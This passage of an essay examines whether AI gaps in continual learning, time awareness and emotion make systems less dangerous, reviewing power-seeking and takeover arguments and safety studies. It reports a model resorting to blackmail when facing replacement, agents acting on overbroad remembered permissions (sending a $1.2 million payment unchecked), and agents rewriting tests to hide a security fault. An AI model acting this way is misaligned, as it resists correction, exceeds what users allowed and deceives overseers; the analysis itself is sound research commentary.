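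Patel's argument from work would predict this, because a company's projects depend on knowledge that its staff have and a new agent lacks. Real tasks also have vaguer goals and no automatic grading. The difference between 79% and 25% suggests that inexperience isn't the whole explanation, since the agents were new to the company in both cases, though inference code may require more inside knowledge. OpenAI could test how much this knowledge matters by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without six months of a team's notes. It could also give the tasks to a good engineer on their first day, who would lack the same knowledge.

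### An empty shelf

Running a business for several months would strain every gap at once, making it hard to tell which gap caused a failure. Suppose an agent runs a simulated shop. A supplier says that coffee takes ten days to arrive, and two weeks later the shelf is empty. The agent may have lost the supplier's message when the harness summarised its session. It may have kept the message but not registered that the days were passing. Or it may have known both things and kept writing a newsletter instead of reordering coffee.

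The way to tell is to run the same shop again and change one thing.

| Change | What the agent probably lacked if the shelf stays full |
|---|---|
| It reads saved notes of every order | Lasting memory |
| It sees the date and time at every step | Awareness of elapsed time |
| A low-stock warning interrupts its other work | A way to shift its priorities |

Each change has to supply only one thing. A reminder on the tenth day that the coffee is due would supply both memory and timing, so if it worked, we wouldn't know which had been missing. If the shelf stays empty after every change, the agent may be bad at forecasting sales. It could also have more than one weakness, so the experiment should also test the changes in combination.

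Testing whether a model can learn from one person's private feedback requires a longer version of the experiments that Asawa and colleagues ran with and without past experience. A fair test of Patel's complaint would assign a model and a new human editor to the same client for three months, and compare both with a model that starts afresh each day.

### Do the gaps limit what AI can do?

The strongest predictions about what these systems could not do have failed. Sutton found it weird to expect doctoral-level expertise from a system whose weights never change, but frozen models now have it in mathematics, though he thought learning mattered less in that field. It is also no longer plausible that a system needs lasting memory for every task that takes a person several days.

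Patel's doubt that systems without human-like learning could automate AI research looks weaker too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic had METR remove much of the supporting evidence from the public version. People still direct this work. A September report from OpenAI describes an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days, while staff set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

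A more modest prediction has held up so far: models do much better at separate, well-defined tasks than at the messier work that makes up most jobs. This doesn't yet show that the lack of continual learning is the reason, because developers can train models most easily on tasks that a computer can mark, and that alone would produce the same pattern.

The two explanations differ on when an agent should fall behind. If it mainly lacks continual learning, it should do about as well as a capable new employee in the first week, then lose ground as the employee learns the job. If the problem is its training, it should be behind from the first day, and the gap needn't grow. The falling scores in SlopCodeBench fit the first prediction, but the programs also grow, so later stages might be harder for anyone. Only a test that follows agents and people through the same job for weeks could show which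 explanation is right.

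## Do the gaps make AI systems less dangerous?

Whether an agent is less dangerous because it learns poorly on the job, loses track of time and has no emotions depends on the kind of danger. Misuse means that a person uses a system to do harm. An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. Loss of control means that a system pursues goals its users and developers don't share, and they can no longer stop it. The best-known arguments that these gaps make AI safer concern loss of control.

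### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), Pinker writes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." On this view, people crave power because natural selection favoured primates that competed for it, and a machine has no such history. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from one of Pinker's books, compares the fear to worrying that jet planes will start carrying off our cattle because they already fly better than eagles.

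Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They write that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do." Orangutans, for example, are among the cleverest animals but live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun still holds this kind of view, predicting that even if AI systems become better than people at research, "we will still be their boss."

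The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees with part of this. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only final goal might be to calculate more digits of pi. He disagrees about what such a machine would do to achieve that goal.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro uses a chess robot to explain the problem. The argument in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) goes roughly like this:

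1. The robot's only goal is to play and win at chess.
2. If someone turns it off, it will play no more chess, so it has a reason to prevent this.
3. If someone changes its goal, it will also play less chess, so it has a reason to protect the goal.
4. More computing power and energy would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire them, even at other people's expense.

The robot could protect itself and seek power without fearing death or enjoying power. Bostrom compares this to filling in a tax return, which few people have a natural drive to do, but most do anyway because not doing it would interfere with so many other things they want. Giving a machine a modest goal may not solve the problem either. A machine that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made 32.

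Pinker and LeCun are therefore right that intelligence needn't include a wish to dominate, but a machine could have other reasons to seek power. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes the drives behind such power-seeking as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted," so Omohundro doesn't think it is inevitable.

### What the argument assumes

Bostrom's argument about survival applies to an agent whose final goal extends into the future. A model that only has to translate a sentence has no obvious reason to keep itself running after it answers. The agent must also plan, and its picture of the world must include the off switch. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to the argument but lists this as one of the steps where its abstractions might mislead. A system that plans only loosely, or only in some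 situations, may not behave as the argument predicts.

The gaps do weaken these assumptions. A model that starts every session blank can't by itself pursue a plan from one month to the next. But a file can hold the goal, just as Otto's notebook held the museum's address. If an agent is instructed to make a shop profitable within a year, and it reads those instructions at the start of every session, it has a goal that extends into the future.

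A single session can also be enough for a model to act dangerously. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's emotion study had learned of its replacement only from emails it read in that session.

Even if an agent can plan, it may not seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would be useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control. As an example, he says he would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe works only if agents lack such scruples or give them very little weight.

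Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make the argument mathematical in 2021. A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose an agent can let someone shut it down, which leaves it in one state for good, or enter a room where it can settle in any of $n$ other states. Suppose also that it cares only about where it ends up, and that each state is equally likely to be the one it values most. Then

$$P(\text{avoiding shutdown is best}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

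With two states in the room, avoiding shutdown is best two thirds of the time. With nine, it is best 90% of the time.

Thorstad replies by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and the room has nine, the same calculation implies that about 91% of agents would choose Dreamland. Either the danger is easy to avoid, or a sensible agent would see that counting sheep for ever is much like being off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want. This seems a good objection to the calculation, since training doesn't assign values at random. It is less effective against the chess robot, whose reason for staying on comes from its particular goal.

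Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little about an agent whose goals we don't know. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. This is fairly reassuring about a coding agent in 2026, but much less so about the systems that people like Bostrom have in mind.

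### Does the tested system stay the same?

Pinker also trusts engineers to test AI before they use it, as they do with other technology. In 2015 he thought human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away and expected plenty of time for corrections. Progress has been faster, so engineers have had less time than he expected. However, the lack of continual learning makes testing easier. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that with frozen weights, "the evaluated object equals the deployed object."

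The same article describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. If its weights are frozen, the test result stays valid until the next version. If it keeps learning from its users, it may gradually learn to give in when they object to a refusal, because many of them will be honest programmers with a good reason for asking. It may then give in to dishonest objections too. New learning could also overwrite CodeBot's safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else it knows, just as learning one task damaged performance on another in the two-weight model.

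*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from a 2026 series of posts on language model agents, considers how an agent's goals might also change. During ordinary training, developers can remove material that teaches bad habits, but an agent learning on the job doesn't have that protection. People who bill by the hour may become less honest about their hours, and an agent that learns from similar incentives could change in the same way. Composer's habit of asking questions to put off risky edits is a mild example.

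An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. Suppose its developers want it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and it keeps facing cases where these goals conflict. It might decide that one of them always comes first. A model without lasting memory would lose this conclusion at the end of the session, but an agent that learns continually could keep it and build on it. The result might be an improvement, such as more concern for animals, or it might be a simple moral theory with appalling consequences.

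The third concern raised in the post is that changes could spread from one agent to others. Several Claude Code agents working on one task can already share a file of instructions, and future agents may share far larger memories or even updates to their weights. If one agent saved a bad lesson, the others would have it too. The post cites Alex Mallen's argument that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread this way, because an agent with that desire has a motive to pass it on.

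Tests before release would also become less informative. Testers could give an agent invented memories, but months of real work contain long chains of cause and effect that are hard to fake. They could instead retest the agent at regular intervals, which would be expensive.

Some kinds of learning are riskier than others. The authors worry most about weight changes that have no limit and that nobody can interpret. They think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents that learn this way, though competition could change that. They also see benefits. If an agent keeps its memories in plain language, people can read what it has learned. Developers could correct a fault as soon as it appeared, and an honest agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better.

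These are mostly predictions, but researchers can already test what happens when agents learn from notes.

### When good notes go bad

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents harmless experiences, let them write notes, and loaded those notes into new sessions with different tasks. In one experiment, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent later received requests with much higher stakes, where investigating would reveal a reason to check with the user first. One agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

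The table shows some of the larger effects. Nothing in the earlier sessions asked for or rewarded the later behaviour.

| Earlier experience | Later behaviour | Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User says to stop asking for confirmation on a chore | Takes a risky action in everyday life without checking | Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 79% |
| User shares bad news and asks for kindness | Prefers the weaker of two poems when the user wrote it | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
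| User describes harm caused by lax feedback | Finds flaws in sound arguments | Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |
| Agent correctly updates outdated software tests | Cheats on coding problems that it can't pass honestly | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |

A related experiment used faulty programs with correct tests. One program gave unknown users an administrator's powers, including the power to delete things. Agents with notes from their earlier repairs hid this fault in 33 of 60 attempts, usually by rewriting the test to require that the program let unknown users delete things. Agents without notes hid it in none of 15 attempts.

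Often the trouble started with the wording of the notes. Of 599 notes about permission, 93% were broader than what the user had said. The paper explains the effect with a simple case in which acting without asking is right in one setting, $c_0$, and harmful everywhere else. An agent that follows a note naming the setting does no harm. If the note leaves the setting out, the agent's rate of harmful actions rises from zero to

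$$P(x \neq c_0)$$

which is the chance that its next task, $x$, belongs to a different setting. If nine out of ten later tasks do, the agent will act harmfully 90% of the time, although the note was good advice when the agent wrote it.

Better notes would not fully solve the problem. Raw transcripts, which leave nothing out, also made Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 act unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases, though the notes usually did more harm.

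Readable memory may also improve safety less than hoped. In the study, how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how much harm it did, so people who read an agent's notes may not spot the dangerous ones.

The researchers designed the simulated scenarios to reveal harm, and most of the models came from one company, so these percentages don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. Notes raised cheating more in the newer Sonnet and Opus models than in the older ones, but barely changed it in Fable 5, the strongest model in the comparison.

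Other research also suggests that memory can make AI systems less reliable. In *MemTrapBench* (2026), models did worse with every kind of memory tested than with no memory, though the tasks were chosen to mislead them. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers someone saying coffee relieved their migraine. It may then recommend coffee and give too little weight to medical advice.

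All of this can happen while the model's weights stay frozen. People will use an agent that combines the model with accumulated memory, so evaluators who test the same model with an empty memory have not tested that agent.

### Old permissions and second doses

Some permissions also expire. A person who hears "don't check with me this afternoon" knows without thinking that the permission has lapsed by the next day. When users in the *Memory Trap* experiments told an agent to prioritise speed "here", only 32 of 575 notes limited the request to that task. The experiments did not test the sense of time, but an agent that is bad at judging whether old information still applies will probably make this kind of mistake more often.

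Poor time tracking could cause ordinary accidents in other ways. Suppose an agent helps someone manage their medicines at home, and they ask whether they can take more paracetamol. The answer depends on whether the last dose was one hour ago or six. The agents that Cheng and colleagues tested often ignored such gaps. Another agent might rely on a patient's test results from yesterday when the patient has since got worse, or take 15 minutes to respond to an alarm that needed a response within one.

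An agent could make any of these mistakes without having goals of its own, and good medical reasoning wouldn't prevent them if the agent never considered the time. Ordinary remedies include putting expiry dates on notes and having a separate program block a second dose until enough hours have passed.

### Too cold or too desperate

According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*, LeCun wants engineers to build empathy and submission to humans into AI systems as "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives." He would also add many simple rules. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* mentions one against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun doesn't claim that a machine without anything like emotion would be safe. His reassurance depends on people choosing the right drives and knowing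 how to install them.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone knows how. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he predicts that without techniques nobody has yet invented, artificial superintelligence (ASI) would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its ends, and would not care who lived or died. His reasoning, in outline, connects the emotional gap with the learning gap:

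1. Human social instincts, such as compassion and guilt, restrain most people.
2. Language models lack these instincts but are mostly nice because they learned from human writing.
3. An AI that invented one new field after another would have to learn far more than human writing contains.
4. It would need some measure of success to keep this learning on track.
5. The more it learned from that measure, the less its original niceness would influence what it did.

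The third step is more demanding than learning a job. Byrnes compares it to everything humanity has worked out since 30,000 BC, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes his view that it is "simply impossible in LLMs." So in Byrnes's view, the learning gap protects us from today's models, and the real danger would be a different kind of AI without that gap.

The last step is the easiest to question. Developers could keep training a system's character while it learned other things. People also interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. Byrnes could answer that human instincts keep pulling people back to their values, whereas a trained character may wear away, though nobody has run a system long enough to find out.

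Current models seem to understand why ruthlessness is wrong. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons. But as with Elliot, a sensible answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do with a real goal and the power to pursue it.

Adding emotion would not necessarily make a system safer, since steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it blackmail more often. A model with no state like desperation couldn't go wrong in that way. This is consistent with Byrnes's concern about the absence of compassion and guilt. People can be dangerous because they panic or because they feel nothing for their victims, and fixing one of these problems would not fix the other.

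The danger also depends on what the emotion is for. The self-regulating machines that Man and Damasio propose would value their own survival directly, whereas Omohundro's chess robot values survival only as a way to play more chess. Giving a machine a stake in its own survival might improve its judgement, but it would also give the machine a reason to resist being turned off that doesn't depend on any other goal.

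### Does the label "generally intelligent" matter?

Whether an AI system counts as a general intelligence makes almost no difference to the risk of misuse. The person who wants to do harm supplies the goal, keeps track of the plan and decides when to act, so the system needs only the skills that the person lacks. Pinker thought an evil genius would struggle partly because they would need a team of perfectly loyal, secretive and competent helpers. AI agents that do skilled work on request could replace some of that team. Developers can make misuse harder by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. This protects less if the system can learn the material later, so frozen weights help.

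Calling a system generally intelligent affects accidents mainly by changing what people expect of it. An employer who hears the label may assume that the system has the abilities that normally go together in a person, such as realising that an old permission has lapsed, and may then check its work less. A list of what the system forgets, ignores or over-applies would help the employer more than a verdict on whether it has reached AGI.

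The risk of losing control of an AI system depends more on how broad its abilities are. A system that tried to take power would probably need to plan, persuade people, obtain resources and cope with surprises. *We're told to fear robots* quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that even a brilliant AI with a design for a faster chip would need factories, energy and materials from around the world. A serious weakness in any of these areas might stop the system, but the risk depends on what it can do with its notes, tools and any people who help it. If lasting memory is only a constitutive requirement, its absence changes what we should call the system but does not make it safer. If it is an enabling requirement, its absence may offer some protection until someone finds a good enough substitute.
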